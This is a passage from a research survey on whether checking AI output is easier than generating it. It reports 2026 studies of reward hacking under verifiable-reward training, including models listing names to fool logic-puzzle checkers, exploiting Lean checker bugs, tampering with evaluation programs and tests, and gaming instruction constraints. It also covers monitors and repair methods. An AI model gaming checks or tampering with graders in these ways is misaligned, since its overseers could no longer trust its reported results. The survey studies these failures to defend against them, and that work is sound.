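An exact checker needs a condition to check, and writing that condition can be as hard as doing the task. In a comment on his later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Formal verification tools could in principle confirm that the code does what he wants, but he would first have to express that in a formal language, which in practice takes at least as much work as writing the code.

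His other example is shopping for a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best according to his long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a test that only the best one would pass. Even a perfect simulation of himself wouldn't be enough, because his long-term values differ from both the values he states and the values his choices reveal. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof started from correct assumptions about what he values.

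One commenter objected that this has nothing to do with NP, because complexity theory covers only questions that someone has stated mathematically, and nobody has stated this one. Counting all the solutions to a logical formula is probably outside NP, yet anyone can describe a method that would work given enough computing power. There is no such method for choosing the refrigerator. The correction is fair, but it makes the difficulty worse for the optimists, because more computing power doesn't help a supervisor who doesn't know what to compute.

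The condition is sometimes easy to write. A sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in sorted order, and this condition is simpler than most fast sorting programs. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much shorter than its proof, and mathematicians had a precise statement for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it.

With most software, people can easily state part of what they want but not all of it. Wei points out that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build but is quick to check. That is true of what a visitor can see, which doesn't include whether the site stores passwords safely. *rethinking verifiability* describes having a language model write test cases from plain-language instructions and then searching for code that passes them. This saves people from writing the tests, but someone still has to judge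 whether the model understood the instructions.

The best reply is that people can recognize what they want without writing it down. One of Wentworth's critics observed that he can tell that his pepper grinder grinds pepper without knowing how to make one. Another argued that civilization depends on people using things they couldn't have invented themselves. The same is true of Leike's smartphone buyers. People benefit greatly from other people's work in fields where nobody has a formal definition of success, and anyone who argues that delegation can't work without one has to explain this.

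Wentworth accepts that people can get the properties they can recognize, but he thinks they miss many of the others. For example, his neck often got sore at a desk, and he only later worked out that the position of his chair, desk and screen was making him hold it at an awkward angle. He had adjusted to the angle without noticing, so he hadn't known to look for the problem when he set up the desk. He thinks most goods have flaws like this, which buyers would gladly pay to fix if they knew about them.

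His critics replied that this doesn't show that verification is harder than generation. To show that, he would need to argue that making a better chair from scratch is easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. One of them accused him of confusing "verification is easier than generation" with "verification is easy". The distinction matters, but it doesn't justify the optimistic view, because checking can be easier than generation and still be too slow or too inaccurate for oversight. For example, if a plan takes 10,000 hours to write and 1,000 to check, a supervisor with ten hours can't check it.

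Wentworth added that a single hard-to-check property can prevent safe delegation if people's survival depends on that property. His possible examples include whether a system is strategically deceiving its supervisors and whether it will build another AI system. A critic replied that supervisors can detect some forms of deception even if they can't rule out all of them. If a training process keeps producing the forms they can detect, they can change it or stop using it. Such detections would be useful evidence about the process, but finding no deception would not establish that a particular system is honest.

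### What the view predicts

Wentworth expects his view and Christiano's to lead to different predictions well outside AI. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would expect to find faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. By his account, Christiano's view implies that such faults are rare. Wentworth also expects large organizations to be deeply dysfunctional, for much the same reason, whereas one critic thinks they often do better than small ones. Others who know Christiano's work said that Wentworth's post misrepresents him, and one added that Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy.

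Wentworth calls his prediction about goods very testable but costly to test. It would need to be more precise. A critic pointed out that almost anything looks improvable to someone who studies it long enough, so the prediction should specify how much research it takes to find the faults. Another suggested counting only improvements that the manufacturer probably already knew about.

Wentworth's prediction about AI research is more relevant to oversight. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposed automating most of the work of generating alignment research and having people focus on evaluating it, which he claimed is a lot easier. Wentworth expects the results to be bad in ways that the people who commissioned them won't notice, because they don't know what to pay attention to. He gives delegating most alignment work some chance of success, but doesn't expect it to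 usually work. Many of the tasks involved would be fuzzy in Bowkis and colleagues' sense.

Further successes in mathematics and programming won't decide between the two views, because we should expect them on either view. The views differ over properties that the check doesn't measure. Wentworth's argument implies that training will improve whatever the verifier measures, while other important properties will often fail to improve, or get worse, without the supervisors noticing. Leike's experiment with school mathematics fits this, since training only for correct answers made solutions less readable. But his team noticed the problem and found a partial remedy, and an optimist can reasonably expect the same to happen with other neglected properties. To find out how often supervisors miss such problems, someone would have to re-examine work they had approved, far more thoroughly than they did.

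## The view that even exact checkers are fragile

Researchers have re-examined a lot of work that exact checkers had approved and found that some of it did not do the intended task. People who hold the third view see this as a warning for supervisors whose standards are less exact.

### Four places where a check can fail

An exact checker may test the wrong condition. IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, adds a constraint to an ordinary request, and a program checks only the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well; three language-model judges scored its answer 9.33 out of 10. When the request also called for exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full credit because it contained five numbers,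 but the judges gave it 2.00. Across five setups with small models, RLVR training on such checks raised the average constraint score from 27 to 45 out of 100 but lowered the average quality of the answers from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

A checker can also test the right condition on too few cases. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao et al., 2026) describes a programming task with two public examples, which used the inputs 3 and 7 and had a correct output of 1 both times. The model in training learned to return 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15.

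The checking program may have a bug. Before version 4.20.0, one of Lean's commands could report success even though the kernel had never checked a complete proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found this failure in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

Or the generator may be able to alter the system around the checker. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team reports an automated review of one of its models working on real software projects. The model tampered with the program that runs the evaluation in 8.25% of its attempts and with the tests in 3.69%.

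Developers can patch a bug in a checker and block the generator's access to the tests. A checker that tests for the wrong condition is harder to fix because someone has to know what people wanted, and additional test cases need a source of correct outputs.

### Rules about trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied one wrong condition in detail by giving models 1,000 logic puzzles of increasing difficulty. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule based on the trains' attributes. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The ordinary checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels.

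A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some answers did this openly. One answer from GPT-5 had the form of a rule but only listed individual cars, so that a train counted as eastbound if it had any car on the list.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, kept the colors and other attributes, and rechecked the same answer. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check and failed the renamed one.

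The models they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral family, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort (the detailed results add up to 83). The smaller GPT-5-nano produced 368, and the full GPT-5 produced four.

Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra effort may go into finding shortcuts instead of better reasoning. But GPT-5-mini also found more genuine rules as its effort rose, solving about 55%, 68% and then 80% of the puzzles. Among the puzzles it did not genuinely solve, the share it answered with a shortcut rose from zero to about 10% and then about 40%. Most of these were among the hardest puzzles, which is a problem because those are the ones where a supervisor is least able to judge an answer.

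The comparison between models can't show that RLVR caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways and Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Two open models trained with RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, produced no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the checker. With the ordinary checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the two scores stayed together throughout. So the choice of checker produced the shortcuts in this model. But all the puzzles are about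 trains, and nobody knows whether the result extends to larger models or other kinds of reasoning.

### Test suites and answer keys

Test suites also reject a lot of good work. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create, is a set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One suite relied on a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests required work beyond what the task described. One task described a single bug, but its tests required fixes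 for three.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so its audit mostly found false negatives, where the tests reject a correct patch. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports false positives. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled.

Tests that are too strict also make a pass less informative, because it may show only that the model has seen the task before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it recalled, from the project's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for at least some tasks.

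OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Over eight months, the pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of those tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

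The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Answer keys contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong. In another study, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them were correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy for wrong references that the survey found to work.

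### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is much stronger than a test suite because a proof covers every case in the formal statement. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. The statement, the axioms and the software around the kernel still need to be checked.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them a program could prove that something was wrong. Other warnings may be harmless, and the collections overlap, so the total isn't an error rate. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For the natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a direct translation of an ordinary problem can change its meaning. In other cases the translator left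 out part of the question or a necessary assumption.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. Anything follows from them, so a proof from them can be valid and still establish nothing. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of certain functions that looked faithful when translated back into ordinary language, although two of its assumptions could not both hold. A program can test for this by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The project's developers warn that none of their checks is perfect.

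An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a similar trick in program verification, where a model can tell the verifier to assume what the model was supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so reviewers can check for added ones.

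Mathematicians often rely on published results that nobody has proved in Lean, so they have to enter them as assumptions. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper, used such assumptions. The researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours looking for errors in them, and it found two that were wrong. One was a faithful translation of a false published claim, and the other did not match its source. Lean's kernel could not have caught either error. The researchers then replaced assumptions with Lean proofs, one at a time.

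The third weak point is the software. In the three DeepSeek proofs, the fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Lean also has a shortcut that accepts the results of compiled code without checking them, and bugs there have produced "proofs" of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will find any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they are a good reason to use a strict checker during training as well as afterwards.

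The statement remains the largest problem, especially when a model writes it. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that automatically translated answers into Lean and then tried to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong. People can avoid much of this error by checking the statement themselves. Reviewers did this for the Riemann hypothesis, but they had an existing definition to compare the statement with. A new concept would need a new definition, and someone would have to decide whether it was the right one.

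### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, had trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with attempts in which the model cheated:

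| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside METR's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. According to R&D World, it detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had evaluated. Another difficulty is that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, The Decoder notes. But the first and last estimates come from the same attempts and differ by a factor of more than 20. An evaluator who recorded only whether each attempt passed would have reported the highest estimate.

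### Whether looser standards do worse

Learned judges are less precise than rule-based programs, and they seem to fail even more often. Gupta and Joshi report that on the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. Researchers have also got language models to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

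This is less clear for people. Anyone who read "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would see that it didn't answer the question, and most people would notice that a list of trains is not a rule. These failures happened because nobody was reading the outputs. They fit Paul Christiano's expectation that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out.

However, people can't look at everything. Each of Lu and colleagues' full-length training runs involved 40,960 attempts, and that was with a small model. Some false positives are also hard to recognize, like the answer from GPT-5 that had the form of a rule. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a fixed check tends to miss things its designers didn't think of, and that people will help only with the outputs they examine and understand.

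### Repairing the checkers

Optimists can reply that developers find and fix faulty software all the time. One method is fuzzing, or running a program on many awkward, automatically generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing checkers before training begins. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic, requests to other software and short programs. They accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs respectively, while stricter versions accepted none. The faults were easy to find. In 94 of 100 trials, a search using only the rewards needed at most two tries to find a wrong output that the arithmetic checker accepted.

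Ray specifies that the result of zero applies only to the generated cases. Strictness can also leave a checker unable to interpret some outputs. In a test of existing checkers for mathematics, the stricter one eliminated the false positives but could interpret only 76% of the outputs, compared with 90% for the more lenient one.

Helff and colleagues' renaming check worked very well, but they had to know that the trains' names were irrelevant and their attributes were not. The check would not detect a different shortcut. Repairs can also create new problems. Yoon and colleagues rewarded answers to which the original model assigned high probability given the request alone, and their model began to repeat phrases. They then limited the reward to a middle range of probabilities, which kept average quality at 4.6, slightly above where it started, but the constraint score reached only 35 instead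 of 45.

Hardening test suites has also had good results. Gupta and Joshi report that one team reduced exploits of its graders from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate. In another case, a repair program fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. But when language models wrote new tests to repair a suite, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

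Lu and colleagues compared repairs made before training with repairs made during it. They built 256 programming tasks with eight kinds of loophole and used a small model that had already seen 3,000 examples of hacking. Without a defense, the model hacked the tests in 36.9% of its attempts over the whole run. Repairing tasks one by one before training fixed only nine of them and did not change that rate. Repairing them during training, as the model's attempts exposed loopholes, reduced it to 0.3%.

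They concluded that checkers need repair during training because some loopholes appear only as the model improves. Their results also point to a simpler explanation, that the early repairs had not been copied to similar tasks. When they copied each early repair to similar tasks, they fixed 192 tasks before training, and hacking fell to 0.05%, as good as the 0.06% they got by copying repairs during training. Repair during training led to somewhat more solved tasks on a separate test (46.7% versus 41.7%), but the error ranges overlap heavily.

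The researchers looked for gaps in sparse test suites by running several passing programs on new inputs and checking whether their outputs disagreed. A disagreement can reveal a gap even when nobody knows the right output. On 32 tasks with only two or three tests each, adding tests where they were needed cut hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. But to write those tests, the researchers needed correct outputs, which they got from a reference solution. A supervisor without a solution would learn that at least one program was wrong, but not which one.

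Late repair was much less successful. When training started from a model that was already hacking heavily, repairs stopped the hacking on the repaired tasks within two steps. On other tasks, which still had loopholes, the model hacked in 85.7% of its attempts.

### Whether any fixed reward stays adequate

The Qwen team goes further in *The Verification Horizon* and claims that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where "policy" means the model in training. They argue that nobody can state everything they want from a piece of software, so every verifier only approximates what people want. Training pushes the model toward outputs that satisfy the verifier, and a stronger model will find more outputs that pass without being what people want. They conclude that developers must keep improving the verifier alongside the model.

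Their main experiment used a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt, including the commands the model ran and the pages it visited. It penalized known shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. During training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts, and the team added them to the list. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed using a listed shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without using a listed shortcut was 40.22% without the monitor and 60.53% with it.

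This is good evidence that monitoring helps, but it doesn't test the claim about fixed rewards. The team compared using no monitor with using one that they kept updating. To see whether the updates were necessary, they would also need to test a monitor whose list never changed. The team also used the updated monitor to determine which attempts were clean, so any shortcut it missed would have counted as a legitimate success.

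The team cites Rice's theorem as independent support. The theorem generalizes Turing's result about halting and implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program does what someone intended. But this is equally true when the generator is weak, so it can't explain why a verifier would become less adequate as the generator improves. A verifier can also avoid the problem by rejecting any program that comes without a proof.

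Some fixed rewards do stay adequate as models improve. The rules for checkmate don't need revision when chess programs get stronger, and a sound Lean kernel still rejects invalid proofs when provers get better. A model may eventually solve every problem in a training set, and then even a perfect checker gives it nothing more to learn from. The Qwen team also counts this saturation as a failure of the reward, but fixing it requires harder problems, not a different checker.

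The claim is much more plausible for the kind of work the team studied, where the task description leaves a lot unspecified and the model can look for answers elsewhere. Even there, some repairs seem to have lasted. The team had already closed several loopholes before the review, and attempts that tampered with the evaluation program passed only 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts in which the model retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. This is only a correlation, since a model may tamper more often with tasks it can't solve, but it suggests that the repairs removed the benefit of some shortcuts but not others.

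Continual repair is difficult for supervisors of more capable systems because someone has to recognize each new shortcut. The Qwen team's reviewer could do so because the record shows when a model opens the original fix. But if a research plan rests on a subtly wrong assumption, even a complete record of how the model wrote the plan may contain nothing that looks like cheating.

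## Whether a checker's small errors stay small under training

If a checker wrongly accepts one answer in a hundred, a model trained against it might end up wrong about one time in a hundred, or almost every time. Studies from 2026 support both outcomes. On the inheritance account, training works despite a checker's errors, and any reward hacking in the trained model comes from mistakes the base model already made. On the amplification account, training can make a rare error common. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies covered different kinds of error.

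### Random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time the model attempted a problem, they reversed the results for its whole group of answers with a fixed probability. They then scored the model on 90 other problems, using the true results. With uncorrupted training, the average score late in the run was 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within one percentage point of that, and with 30% it stayed within about two. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

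The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain this tolerance. In the earlier example, the two answers that passed each had an advantage of +1.73, and the six that failed each had −0.58. Reversing all eight results changes these to −1.73 and +0.58. If that happens 20% of the time, the average advantage of a correct answer is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73, or about +1.04, so training still pushes in the right direction at 60% of its former strength.

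Reversing the results for individual answers did more damage than reversing them for whole groups, because it can change which answers in a group look best. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864 for individual answers, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training, although the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of when noise defeats training altogether. It depends on the Youden index, J, which is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. In their simplified model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

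$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, however slowly. If J is below zero, they take over. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate". When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, learning did switch direction at J = 0.

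The theory describes what happens eventually, but real training stops long before then. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 after clean training. They also describe a study that reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with none reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

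The theory also assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, but a real checker tends to accept the same wrong answers every time. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 1% are a particular wrong answer that the checker always accepts, and 49% are other wrong answers that it rejects. The checker accepts all the correct answers and one in fifty of the wrong ones, so J is 0.98. If training then eliminates everything the checker rejects and leaves the rest in proportion, about 98% of answers are correct and 2% are wrong. The checker accepts all the remaining wrong answers, so J is zero and the rewards no longer favor correct answers over wrong ones. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, in which case J gives only the direction of training at that moment.

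### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Persistent errors don't always cause much trouble. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors in a test suite that people use in practice. Zhang trained the main model, a Qwen programming model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 Python tasks in two ways, changing only the tests that determined the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and specified the main analyses before collecting the data.

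The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, the model trained on the better tests was only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang's upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. An audit of all 2,821 suspicious programs that the original tests had rewarded found that about 48% were genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed the larger test sets for reasons other than real bugs. Two other small models gave similar results, with 45% and 63% genuinely wrong.

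Three observations favor the view that the models inherited these errors rather than learning them in training. The false positives were about as common in the first steps of training as later. The base models already wrote the same wrong programs before training. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, which would be surprising if the model had learned a single trick.

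A quick check before training also predicted where false positives would occur. Zhang took 16 answers per task from the base model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with false positives during training. Gupta and Joshi add that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. This is encouraging for anyone maintaining checkers, but the check requires a better set of tests to compare against. The result also covers only small models and short runs, and Zhang makes no claims beyond them.

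### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Plesner and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings rose. They ran each judge only once and did not establish what went wrong, but reward hacking would produce this pattern.

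In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the word "python" triggered a false positive, the trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the trigger was an answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The damage depended on the product of how much the trigger raised an answer's advantage and how often the model used it at the start of training. Models also learned to avoid false negatives, for example by answering in Chinese when the checker rejected English.

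Occasional correct rewards were of limited help. With a perfect checker used every ten steps, progress was delayed rather than stopping at a plateau. Preventing collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues gave models access to the program that graded them. Gupta and Joshi report that only two of eight models learned to hack it through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of their attempts, and their performance on the intended task collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all. Filtering out the examples that didn't do the intended task removed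 the hacking that models had learned from them.

These results fit both accounts. The hacking came from earlier training, as the inheritance account says, but it grew from 1.2% of the examples to most of the behavior, so inherited errors can become common. To predict how common an inherited error will be after training, we need to know how training changes the mix of answers that the checker accepts.

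### Why the mix should stay the same

For a single problem, the training objective described earlier is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. So the derivative with respect to π(y) must equal the same constant c for every answer:

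$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - \beta = c$$

Solving for π(y) gives the rule for the ideal model described earlier:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Any two accepted answers, a and b, both have a reward of 1, so the exponential factor cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}$$

Training makes accepted answers more common but doesn't change their proportions relative to one another. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes this known result as a filter. The result is the strongest theoretical support for the inheritance account, and it holds for any β above zero.

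The result is reassuring only when the base model is right much more often than it makes an error that the checker accepts. Compare two problems and assume that the checker accepts every correct answer:

| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the base model | 30% | 0.1% |
| Accepted but wrong answers from the base model | 3% | 1% |
| Share of wrong answers that the checker accepts | 4.3% | 1.0% |
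| Youden index | 0.957 | 0.990 |
| Wrong answers as a share of accepted answers | 9% | 91% |
| Pass rate after ideal training with β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Correct answers after the same training | 91% | 9% |

The checker is better on the harder problem by the usual measures, since it accepts a smaller share of the wrong answers and has a higher Youden index. Yet ten out of eleven accepted answers are wrong, because the model hardly ever finds the right one. Training raises the model's accuracy from 0.1% to 9%, but anyone who sees only the 99.6% pass rate will think the model has nearly mastered the problem.

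This is a serious problem for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, because an error rate measured on problems the model can usually solve is a poor guide to the rate on problems it can barely solve. Consistent with this, Helff and colleagues found that most of GPT-5-mini's shortcuts came on the hardest puzzles.

The filter can even look like amplification. Suppose training uses equal numbers of the two problems in the table. Before training, most accepted answers come from the easier problem, and about 12% of all accepted answers are wrong. After training, the model passes almost every time on both problems, so the harder one contributes half of the accepted answers. The wrong share rises to about 50%, even though the mix on each problem hasn't changed. Li and colleagues warn that studies often report this pooled share. In their setup, filtering alone raised it by 0.057.

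### Why real training departs from the filter

The derivation describes the best possible model under a drift penalty. Real training takes many small steps toward that model and may stop before reaching it, and some teams, including Mistral's and Zhang's, use no penalty. Ordinary gradient steps also raise the probability of the likelier of two accepted answers relative to the other, as Li and colleagues show for a model with separate parameters for each problem. This would favor the correct answer on the easier problem in the table and the accepted error on the harder one, where the outcome would be even worse than 91%.

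In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting mix in a small simulated task. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, training increased the share of correct answers. When 30% were wrong, the share rose and then fell. When 50% were wrong, it fell throughout training, even though the checker's reward kept rising. Under the filter, the share of correct answers could not have fallen.

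A language model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, their checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one.

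Suppose the checker accepts "07" for 6 × 8 but rejects it for the other 63 problems. Each rejection makes "07" less likely, even for 6 × 8, because the problems share parameters. If the checker accepts "07" for all 64 problems, no rejection makes it less likely, and each acceptance makes it more likely for the other problems too.

Li and colleagues measured the hack fraction, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over problems. It was 0.128 in the base model. After training, it was 0.025 when the checker accepted a different error on each problem and 0.160 when it accepted the same error on all 64. Accuracy was 97.4% with different errors and 84.0% with a shared one. When they gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer made a clear difference, so the effect seems to come from sharing parameters across problems.

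The fall to 0.025 is much clearer than the rise to 0.160. The ten runs with a fully shared error ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, below the starting value. The rise was clear under other settings. With a learning rate three times higher, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by 0.600 on average. With GRPO it rose by 0.663. Whether hacking rises or falls thus depends on how training is done as well as on the error, but hacking was higher when more problems shared the error, except at one learning rate where training broke down.

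The analysis also gives a rough condition for when other problems push up the probability of an accepted error. Some share of the total probability that the model gives to "07" across the 64 problems falls on problems that accept "07". The push is upward if that share exceeds the overall pass rate. If the share is 40%, training promotes "07" while the model passes 30% of the time and suppresses it once the model passes 60% of the time. The experiment doesn't fully meet the condition's simplifying assumptions, so the condition indicates the direction of the push but doesn't predict its size.

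This matters for deciding which errors to repair. Li and colleagues exposed a model to both kinds of error and compared two patches that removed the same number of errors. One removed the error shared by every problem, and the other removed the errors specific to single problems. Removing the shared error led to accuracy 8 points higher at the learning rate their selection rule chose, and 38 points higher at a larger one. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reflect the difference.

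Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree. Zhang's leaky tests accept different wrong programs for different tasks, while overwriting the grader in Countdown-Code works on every task. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the relevant quantities in those studies. Li and colleagues' evidence comes from a workshop paper on a toy model, and they put the errors into the base model themselves. Their explanation also implies that errors specific to one task should have become rarer in Zhang's study, but they stayed about as common as before.

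### Seven ways to make a checker worse

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested several kinds of checker error on a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action by citing which of ten features of the situation mattered. Because there were only 124,416 possible situations, a program could work out the right reasons exactly. The researchers degraded this exact checker in seven ways, trained the model against the degraded versions, and scored every answer with the exact one.

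The model's explanations scored 0.731 before training with a checker and 0.871 after training against the exact checker. One degraded checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize unnecessary ones. The model trained against it learned to cite more features, in one case eight when only three mattered. At the end of training, this checker gave the explanations a score of 0.940, but their true score had fallen to 0.667.

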